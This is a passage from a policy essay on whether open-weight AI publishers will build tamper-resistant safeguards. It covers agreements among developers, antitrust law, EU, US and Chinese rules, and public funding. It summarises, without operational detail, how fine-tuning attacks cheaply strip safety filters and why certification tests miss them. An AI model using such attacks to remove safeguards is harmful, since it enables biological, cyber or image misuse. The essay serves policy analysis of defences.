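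In Canada, a proposal to make such pills compulsory met more resistance. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* explains that the pills reduced snorting and injecting, but that most opioid deaths in the country did not involve snorted or injected pills. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by requiring resistance to whatever attack the first protected release happened to survive. If that release withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning, 500 steps might become the standard, even though someone misusing the model could easily run 5,000.

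A convincing demonstration might also persuade governments not to restrict open weights more severely. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie sets out measures the US government could take if open-weight models made biological weapons too easy to build, and hopes that built-in safeguards will become robust enough to make those measures unnecessary. But if a company advertised its protection as durable and someone published a version with it removed the following week, regulators and rival developers would have good reason to give up on tamper resistance, including better methods not yet tried at scale.

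## Agreements among developers

In the invented example, one protected release stopped 15 of 300 misusers, and protection by all the leading publishers would stop another 150. Publishers could try to achieve this by agreeing to protect their models together. Whether a partial agreement would help depends on what misusers can do with the models outside it.

### How much one abstainer matters

For some hazards, an agreement has no benefit if even one developer stays out. Biology is close to being such a case, because someone who needs an established fact about a pathogen can get it from any model that can provide it. Even a unanimous agreement would leave older models in circulation, so it could only stop future models from giving more help than the older ones do.

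Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes the same difficulty in another setting. American laboratories could limit access to their newest models to keep Chinese companies from copying the models' abilities by distillation. But if several laboratories have comparable models, access to any one could be enough.

In cybersecurity, attackers benefit from having a stronger model, so it matters which developers join an agreement. Suppose that protection worked and that the only open models were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which score 54, 32 and 24 percent on ExploitBench. If Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3, attackers would have fallen back on K3 and lost 22 percentage points. If Moonshot had then protected K3 as well, they would have lost another 8. But if Moonshot had acted alone, attackers would have lost nothing. An agreement among the two or three strongest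 publishers could therefore be useful without the rest, at least until someone else caught up. However, they would have to remove abilities that defenders want.

Agreements would work differently again for sexual imagery, because many of the people who misuse image generators make little effort. Suppose there are five popular tools, and each misuser tries two at random before giving up. If two of the tools are protected, 10 percent of misusers fail, rising to 30 percent with three, 60 percent with four, and 100 percent with all five. Each developer that joins therefore prevents more misuse than the one before. Real misusers would fail less often than this, because they tell one another which tools work and some would return to old models like Stable Diffusion 1.5.

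### Five developers

Suppose five publishers each earn 100 from unprotected models, and protection costs each of them 1. Each publisher gets 10 of its revenue from customers who would leave a protected model for an unprotected rival. If all five publishers protect their models, these customers stay because they have no unprotected rival to move to. Suppose also that protection by all five is worth 10 to each publisher, perhaps because it helps prevent a disaster that would bring restrictions on all of them.

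For a hazard like biology, the publishers get that 10 only if they all protect their models. For a hazard like sexual imagery, each protected model might be worth 2 to every publisher. The table shows what a publisher earns in each case.

| What the publisher does | One abstainer undoes the benefit | Each member adds to the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves protection out, like everyone else | 100 | 100 |
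| Protects alone | 89 | 91 |
| Protects along with all the others | 109 | 109 |
| Abstains while the other four protect | 140 | 148 |
| Protects while one other abstains | 89 | 97 |

All five publishers would rather earn 109 each than 100. But if only one abstains, it takes 10 from each of the other four and earns at least 140, so each publisher is tempted to abstain. If all five abstain, each earns 100 again. The temptation is greater in the right-hand column because a lone abstainer still gets most of the benefit that the others pay for.

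With *n* publishers and a shared benefit *G* that depends on all of them, staying in the agreement pays if

*G* > *c* + (*n* − 1)*sR*

This is the earlier condition for a lone developer, *b* > *c* + *sR*, except that the lost revenue counts *n* − 1 times because an abstainer takes customers from every other member. With the figures above, *G* must exceed 41. If protection annoys only 2 percent of customers, as a narrow biology filter might, *G* need only exceed 9. The abstainer would then earn 108, one less than if it stayed in the agreement. With eleven publishers the threshold rises to 21, so an agreement that five publishers would keep could still fail among eleven.

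Even when nobody would gain by leaving, each publisher has to trust the others enough to join. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyzed this problem for companies that might neglect safety in order to develop faster. In their model, a company compares what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from not cooperating, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. Treat the other four publishers as a group that either all protect or all don't. With the 2 percent figure, a publisher should protect if

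109*p* + 97(1 − *p*) > 108*p* + 100(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 75 percent. With the 10 percent figure, no amount of trust is enough, because abstaining pays more whatever the others do.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder among close competitors, since a small advantage could put one of them ahead. They cite an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues in which leading developers take more risks when a rival is close. Open-weight publishers are very close competitors. Z.ai, for example, matched Kimi K3 within weeks.

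### What could offset the temptation

Publishers could share their protection methods. This would save each of them at most 1, the cost of protection, so it would barely reduce the temptation to abstain, which is 31. Sharing would help more if it produced filters that kept more ordinary biology. With five publishers, each percentage-point reduction in *s* lowers the gain from abstaining by 4.

They could also reserve benefits for members, such as warnings about new attacks or eligibility for certain contracts. In the biology-like case with *s* at 10 percent, these benefits would have to be worth more than 31 to each publisher. In the imagery-like case with *s* at 2 percent, a lone abstainer would earn 116, so benefits worth a little over 7 would be enough.

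Repeated dealings also help, because publishers release models again and again. Suppose an abstainer gains 31 in the first year, after which the others drop their protection for good and everyone earns 100 instead of 109. Let *v* be what the publisher thinks 1 next year is worth today. Keeping the agreement pays if

9*v* / (1 − *v*) > 31

so *v* must be above 0.775. If the others take two years to respond, it must be above 0.88. A company that is running out of money may not value the future that highly.

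Open weights make cheating fairly easy to detect, since rivals can download a new model and attack it. But Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A promise to "filter biology" could refer to the strict threshold that O'Brien and colleagues used or the loose one that removed far less. A promise that the model will withstand a stated amount of fine-tuning is easier to check.

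Retaliation has the drawback of putting four more unprotected models into circulation. The abstainer's model also stays available once released, so the threat is useful only if it prevents the release.

An outside authority can make an agreement more credible. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes for industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry's institute inspects plants and shares good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. One possible reason is the institute's agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose real penalties.

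### What existing agreements promise

Open-weight publishers have no common standard for deciding what is safe to release. Transformer notes that after OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Several groups could produce a standard, but their published commitments fall well short of promising to protect weights.

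The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 covers the subject most fully. In it, Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, and tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to make robust. They sort models into three zones. Under the framework, a developer can publish a green-zone model outright, because the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone one. A developer following this scheme would have a reason to filter a model's training data if doing so moved the model from yellow to green.

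However, the framework contains only recommendations. It does not commit Z.ai to filtering the next GLM or making it resist tampering, and it does not bind any other publisher. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which requires no change to the weights.

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement when they discuss how open models benefit defenders and competition, but not when they discuss filtering or tamper resistance. On 24 July, a group of companies had published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry risks. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, but do not commit to putting safeguards in the weights.

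The letter does show that publishers can organize quickly when they agree. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Amazon and OpenAI. Together, these six publish many of the leading open-weight models from outside China. They lose nothing by defending their freedom to publish, but might lose customers if they made their models tamper-resistant.

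The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, has a narrower membership: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No start-up belongs to it, and neither do Nvidia, Mistral or any Chinese publisher. Just Security says the forum helps members share information, which could include filtering methods, but mentions no commitment to protect open weights. An agreement among only these six would leave out most of the publishers whose models a misuser might choose.

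At the White House on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of those steps requires tamper resistance. An auditor could test whether a company's published safeguards survive fine-tuning, but only if the company had claimed they would.

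A biology agreement would need Chinese publishers as well as American ones, so talks between the two governments matter more than any of these groups. Axios reported that after the September summit in Washington, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. As that summit opened, Hedlin wrote that what the US government should do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. After a further meeting in November, President Trump said the two sides agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither government has announced a commitment on safeguards in open weights.

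### Hosting platforms

Most people get open weights from a few websites, so those sites could enforce an agreement that developers can't enforce themselves. Hugging Face or ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese site, could test each large new model for tamper resistance before listing it and limit some downloads to verified users. Tse and colleagues see these platforms as the natural place for such controls once a developer has given up its own.

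In the five-developer example, a platform's refusal to list the abstainer's model would remove the temptation to abstain only if the abstainer lost more than 31 of the 40 it gained from the others, or over three-quarters. Large customers could still download the model from the publisher's own site.

Re-uploaded copies set a tighter limit, because they can appear under other names and in altered or compressed form. Tse and colleagues report that these copies often lack the original developer's restrictions on use. Two-thirds of the uncensored models that Garcia and colleagues counted were compressed copies, so a platform that deleted one model might still have to find several copies of it.

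Software can help a platform recognize copies of a model, either by inferring which original they came from or by checking for a watermark in the weights. Someone with enough skill can defeat both methods, but file size is harder to get around. At one byte per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, while Inkling would take up nearly a terabyte. Fewer sites will host a file that large for free, so platforms have more control over the biggest models than over small image generators.

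Hugging Face and Alibaba may not want to require tamper resistance on their platforms. Hugging Face signed the July letter and depends on developers who upload their models there, while Alibaba would be setting rules for its own Qwen. If only one platform had the requirement, developers could move to the other. The two companies would then need their own agreement, although that should be easier to reach than one among eleven companies.

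### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree on what they will sell may break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

In the five-developer example, an agreement to protect models works partly because customers who dislike protection have nowhere else to go. A court might see that lack of choice as the harm antitrust law exists to prevent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangers the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Just Security likewise warns that public-safety arguments do poorly even when courts weigh benefits and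 harms.

Fear of antitrust claims already limits what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. In September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

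Publishers can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing a filter and letting each company decide whether to use it, or by having a standards body write a test that companies adopt separately. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests a standards body for AI safety in general. Another warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts oppose an antitrust exemption but want guidance from the enforcement agencies. Just Security points out that guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

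The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would create an exemption. Companies could exchange information, software and data to reduce certain AI risks, including help with biological and offensive cyber weapons. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they notified the Justice Department first. (*Just Security*'s contributors support the bill and helped shape it.)

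Sharing a biology filter would fit the bill's wording well. An agreement to use one might count as a limit on training, but the companies would have to prove that reducing the risk was practically their only purpose. The bill doesn't cover risks from sexual imagery. Its provision on sharing information and assistance also doesn't permit boycotts, so it wouldn't protect publishers that jointly pressed a platform to drop a model whose developer hadn't joined them.

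Companies had asked for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The same suspicion would apply to tamper resistance if large companies agreed on tests that small publishers couldn't afford to pass.

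### Trading a safe harbour for open releases

In a Manhattan Institute brief published in October 2026, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that laboratories claiming a safe harbour from antitrust law should, in return, commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations. They want laboratories to be able to cooperate on security and developers to have American models they can plan around.

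The safe harbour could be a members-only benefit that discourages laboratories from staying out of an agreement on tamper resistance. But the laboratories would be promising to publish their models, and whether they also protected them would depend on the evaluation. If evaluators tested a model only as published, ordinary refusal training might be enough to pass. If they compared a tampered copy with existing open-weight models, a laboratory could pass by waiting for rivals to catch up. A laboratory would have a strong reason to filter its training data only if evaluators tampered with the model and required the tampered copy to stay within a fixed limit.

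The trade would give misusers more unprotected models to choose from if the evaluation were weak, but a strict evaluation could give customers who avoid Chinese models several good protected ones. Those customers would then find it harder to leave any one publisher over its protection. Moonshot and Z.ai would have little reason to join, since the trade is aimed at American laboratories that want to cooperate with one another. Someone looking for hazardous biology could still download a Chinese model that had learned it.

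## Legal requirements and public money

Moonshot and Z.ai would gain little from an agreement designed for American laboratories, but a government can act without a publisher's consent. It can fine developers that leave out protection, refuse to buy their models, or pay others to build protected ones. A large enough fine would make a developer protect its own model. Misusers would then turn to other publishers, so the effect on misuse depends on whether the law also applies to those publishers.

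### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

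The EU AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so developers of those models have the same safety duties whether the weights are open or closed.

The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore need much stronger safeguards than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

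The chapter doesn't say how robust is "sufficiently" robust. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and holding back the weights at first, but not tamper-resistant training by name. Each developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk and leaves a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it or keep the model off the market. (The chapter also mentions recalling a model, which achieves little once people have copies.)

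A strict regulator could use these rules to require protection before publication, at least where a filter would bring the tampered model under the developer's limit. Waiting for rivals to catch up would help a developer less than under a policy based on marginal risk, because the limit doesn't automatically rise with the best open model. Waiting might still work sometimes, since the drafters wanted the rules to cover only the most advanced models, and a model that enough rivals had overtaken could stop being covered.

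The chapter also favours narrow protection. Its example of good practice is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's biomedical abilities.

Some capable open models may not be subject to these duties because they use only a fraction of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Beam, which uses 23 billion weights per token, would have to be trained on about 72 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only one by one.

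Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese publisher was on the list. A company that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

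A fine changes the developer's inequality. Let *K* be the penalty for an unprotected release and *e* the chance of having to pay it. The developer does better with protection if

*b* + *eK* > *c* + *sR*

Suppose a company with a turnover of 1,000 earns 100 from the model, so that *K* is 30. If *e* is 25 percent, the expected fine is 7.5, which is more than the 6 needed when protection reduces revenue by 5 percent, but far less than the 41 needed when it reduces revenue by 40 percent. In the second case the company would rather risk the fine, unless the Commission also threatened to take the model off the European market.

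The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They therefore cover Moonshot and Z.ai as well as Mistral, though collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be harder. A publisher can also exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did for some Llama models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product may itself take on the developer's duties. That gives honest companies a reason to avoid the model, but people who want to misuse it can still download it.

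### SB 1047 and the duty for derivatives

California's legislature passed a more specific rule in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. They would also have had to explain how their testing accounted for later changes to the model.

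Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its new developer only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The 10,000-step attack on the biology filter cost about $200, so the original developer would have kept its duty of reasonable care for almost every tampered copy. Durable protection would have been valuable evidence that it had met that duty.

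The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in a Fortune essay in August 2024 that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused the model, although no developer can foresee every use. Other supporters of open models feared that companies would have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The final text limited that duty to copies under the developer's control but kept the duty of care for derivatives.

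For biology, the objection was stronger in 2024 than it would be now, because O'Brien and colleagues had not yet published their filter. It remains strong for cyberattacks. A developer can hardly take reasonable care to install a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, so courts might have expected very little of developers, or decided that the only careful choice was not to publish the model.

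Under the bill, a developer would also not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not have excused an unprotected model by pointing to another covered model that was equally dangerous, which is one form of the displacement argument.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. For example, the genome model Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

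### American rules now

California adopted a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't require safeguards in open weights to survive tampering. It may even discourage a company from promising this, because the company can face a penalty for breaking a published commitment but probably not for leaving the subject out of its framework. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

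Lawfare describes a June 2026 federal executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Early access could be especially useful for open-weight models, because testers could fine-tune a copy while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. But the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and foreign developers don't have to take part.

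### China's safety framework

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. Research institutes and companies helped draft the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to a notice from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

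Chinese officials had this concern before GLM-5.3. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the previous version.

The framework is non-binding guidance. In the interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (华侨网, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. The interviewer adds that the new version specifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Such rules, like licence terms, restrain only people willing to obey them.

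China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and they cover both open and closed models. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that these rules mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the dangers of advanced models.

A binding Chinese requirement could matter more than an American or European one because it would cover Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models misusers would most likely switch to.

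### No accepted test

To require tamper resistance, a regulator needs a way to tell whether a model has it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's Cyberspace Administration, says that the country urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails and of back doors in open-source components.

The difficulty also exists outside China. In an ordinary safety test, testers send requests to a model and read its answers, which reveals only part of what someone with the weights could get out of it. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and attack them by fine-tuning, editing, merging with other models and several other methods. They note that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these methods. In one case, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that its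 developer had tried to remove.

Repeating the same attack can also change the verdict. The TAR experiments showed that the outcome could depend on the order of the attacker's training examples. Suppose an attack succeeds with one random order in ten. A tester who tries it five times has a 41 percent chance of finding the weakness, because

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A misuser needs 22 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They can keep trying for months after the model is certified, and need only one success to publish the result.

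A workable standard for tamper resistance would have to state the hazardous subject, the attacks, the attacker's budget and data, and how much ability in that subject counts as failure. Even then, passing would show only that the model had withstood the attacks known at the time of testing. Regulators certify fire doors in much the same way, for a stated number of minutes in a stated fire. Unlike fires, however, attacks can be designed to defeat a particular model after its release, and the people who design them can publish their methods.

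Regulators could instead require a process, such as filtering listed kinds of biology from the training data. Before the main training run, an auditor could inspect the filter and check samples of what it removed and what it let through. This requirement is easier to enforce than a promise about future attacks. But a company can follow the process and still get a poor result, which is how Casper and colleagues see OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss. Requiring both a data inspection and a tampering test would catch more failures than either alone, though it would cost small publishers more.

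Tse and colleagues point out that there are no agreed risk thresholds specific to open weights. Without them, a regulator couldn't use even a perfect test to decide whether to allow a model.

### Downloads cross borders

A legal requirement that covers only some countries has the same gaps as an agreement that covers only some publishers. If the United States and the European Union required tamper resistance but China didn't, people who wanted to misuse a model could still download an unprotected Chinese one.

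Nearly every country with a publisher of capable open models would therefore have to adopt a tamper-resistance mandate for it to work against biological misuse. For cyberattacks, the mandate is mainly needed in the country that has the leading open model at the time.

Governments can regulate some of the ways models cross a border. They could require hosting companies to check foreign models before renting them to customers, or require download sites to remove unprotected models above a certain size. Hosting rules would work fairly well for businesses that rent the largest models, but would have little effect on people who already have the files.

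Suppose protection would drive away 10 percent of a developer's revenue, and a hosting rule blocks the unprotected alternative for customers who account for half of that loss. Then *s* in the inequality falls from 10 to 5 percent, and with *R* = 100 and *c* = 1 the developer needs a gain of 6 instead of 11. The share of misusers who switch to an unprotected model might hardly change. A mandate can therefore remove much of the commercial argument against protection while barely weakening the displacement argument.

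### How weak regulation can backfire

A mandate also has to apply to the right company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that develop a product in turn. The first makes a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. The second adapts the model for a particular use and can improve both further. The companies agree beforehand on how to divide the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, with penalties strict enough that they comply.

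Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no regulation would. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of the two companies earns 4 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 2 units, because a third would cost it 5 and earn it only 4, so the product ends up with 4 units.

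Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have at least 3.5. The general-purpose developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
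| Developer must reach 2.5, specialist must reach 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.75 | 13.75 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe and moves the whole cost to the specialist. The last row shows the other main finding, that a stronger rule on both companies can leave both better off. Each company wants the other to add more safety than the other would choose to add, and the stronger rule lets each rely on the other doing so.

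For open weights, the general-purpose developer is the publisher, and the specialist could be a company that turns the model into hospital software. If only the software company has a legal duty, the publisher has less reason to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and the software company has to add its own each time. SB 1047 would have put the main duty on the publisher. Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, but a law based only on the setting could have the problem that Laufer and colleagues describe.

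The result depends on assumptions that describe honest businesses better than people who misuse AI. In the model, safer products earn more, everyone obeys the law, and the specialist never removes safety that the developer added. A specialist intent on misuse would want to remove it and would ignore the legal minimum. The model also leaves out free foreign rivals that customers could switch to. The result is a good argument against regulating only the companies that use open models, but it doesn't show that regulating publishers would reduce misuse.

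### Barring Chinese models from federal work

Some American proposals would change which models people buy without requiring anyone to protect weights. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open models. They started with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

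In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customization. A committee aide told CNBC, in a passage reposted on Slashdot, that the investigation also covered whether American companies had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

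The House chairmen published their report on 20 November. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. A 2025 bill from the leaders of the House China committee would have barred federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, 2025). The chairmen's proposal goes further because a rule for contract work would also bind private companies that serve the government.

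The rule would bar models based on their country of origin, regardless of their safeguards. A contractor could use Amazon's unprotected Ergo but not a version of GLM with the hazardous biology filtered out. The rule would probably lower *s* only slightly, since customers who dislike protection could still choose an unprotected American model.

It could also raise *R*, the revenue from an American open model, as contractors switched from Chinese models. But the developer's loss from protection is *sR*, so each percentage point of lost customers would then mean more lost revenue. Misusers wouldn't be affected, since they don't bid for federal contracts.

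### Buying protected models

The government could instead favor models it considers safe. Hedlin wants it to build on the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models. Agencies that benefit from customizing a model and running it themselves would prefer secure, high-performing American open models to closed ones.

The preference would affect *b*, the gain from protection, only if "secure" included resistance to tampering. An agency might reasonably care more about hidden back doors or attackers hijacking an AI agent. If any secure American open model qualified, the preference would mainly add to *R*, whether or not the developer protected the weights.

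The difference is large enough to change the developer's decision. The table starts from a developer with *R* = 100, *c* = 1 and *s* = 10 percent, and uses invented figures for each policy. The last column is *b* − *c* − *sR*, and the developer protects its model only if this is positive.

| Policy | *s* | *R* | *b* | Net gain from protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 0 | −11 |
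| Contractors may not use Chinese models | 9% | 105 | 0 | −10.45 |
| Agencies prefer any American open model | 10% | 110 | 0 | −12 |
| Agencies spend the same 10 only on protected models | 10% | 100 | 10 | −1 |
| A prize of 50 for a protected model, with a 40 percent chance of winning | 10% | 100 | 20 | 9 |

The two policies that pay developers whether or not their models are protected barely change the result, and one makes it slightly worse. Spending the same 10 only on protected models nearly closes the gap. It would close the gap completely if the protection were a narrow filter that drove away 5 percent of customers, because the developer would then need only 6.

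*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* requests grants for datasets and evaluation tools, which would mostly reduce *c*. Because *c* is only 1 here, even free filtering tools would leave the developer short by 10. The tools would be worth more if they helped companies filter out less of the harmless biology, since that would lower *s*.

### An advance market commitment

The prize in the table is a simple form of Hedlin's main proposal, an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria, then promise to pay laboratories that develop open-weight models meeting them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to reach tens of billions of dollars to attract enough private investment.

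Health funders have used the same idea for vaccines. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward a pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. The money raised the price that manufacturers received for early doses. The funders paid only when countries ordered the vaccine, so they did not risk paying for one that nobody wanted.

A payment for an AI model would need a similar condition. Otherwise, a developer could be paid for a model that passed the safety test but was so awkward to fine-tune that hospitals ignored it. The government could tie part of the payment to what customers spend on running or fine-tuning the model, since download counts are too easy to inflate.

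If the prize is *A* and the developer's chance of winning it by protecting the model is *w*, protection pays when

*wA* > *c* + *sR*

A prize of 500 with a 10 percent chance of winning would make even a method that cut revenue by 40 percent worthwhile, because the expected payment of 50 exceeds the 41 needed. Public money on Hedlin's scale could therefore fund protection that no commercial customer would pay for. That may not be a good use of public money, however, because the government would be paying developers to publish models that many honest users didn't want.

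The lack of a test for tamper resistance is a serious problem here too, because a developer that expects a large payment has a strong incentive to train its model to pass whatever test is used. The government could pay half on delivery and the rest a year later if outside teams with a fixed budget had failed to undo the protection. The developer would then bear some of the risk that its safeguards were weaker than they looked.

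Such a prize also does nothing about existing unprotected models. In the earlier invented example, a protected release stopped 15 of 300 misusers. If the government paid $100 million for that release, it would have spent about $6.7 million per misuser stopped. That would be money well spent if one of the 15 would otherwise have started an epidemic, but very expensive if they would only have made a few fake nude pictures.

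Hedlin also suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight developers train on the answers of the best closed models. This could produce a more capable open model and raise *R*. The seller could make protection a condition of the sale, for example by withholding answers about hazardous biology, which would give the buyer a reason to protect the model without using public money.

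### Would a mandate hand the market to foreign developers?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry paper, warns that premature restrictions would stifle competition or "drive innovation overseas". Hedlin similarly argues that banning American open weights would leave the world to download Chinese models and make the safety risks worse. Requiring a biology filter is much milder than a ban. But companies with profitable closed models may stop publishing weights altogether if they can't predict whether they will pass a tampering test, or if they are held responsible for every derivative.

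The strength of this objection depends on how broad the required protection is. If a biology filter drives away customers who bring in 2 percent of revenue, foreign publishers can gain at most that 2 percent. If the law requires training that hinders all fine-tuning, and customers who bring in 40 percent of revenue leave, the objection is probably right. Chinese models also took the lead among open models without help from any American mandate, through the strengths the House chairmen listed in their letter to DoorDash.

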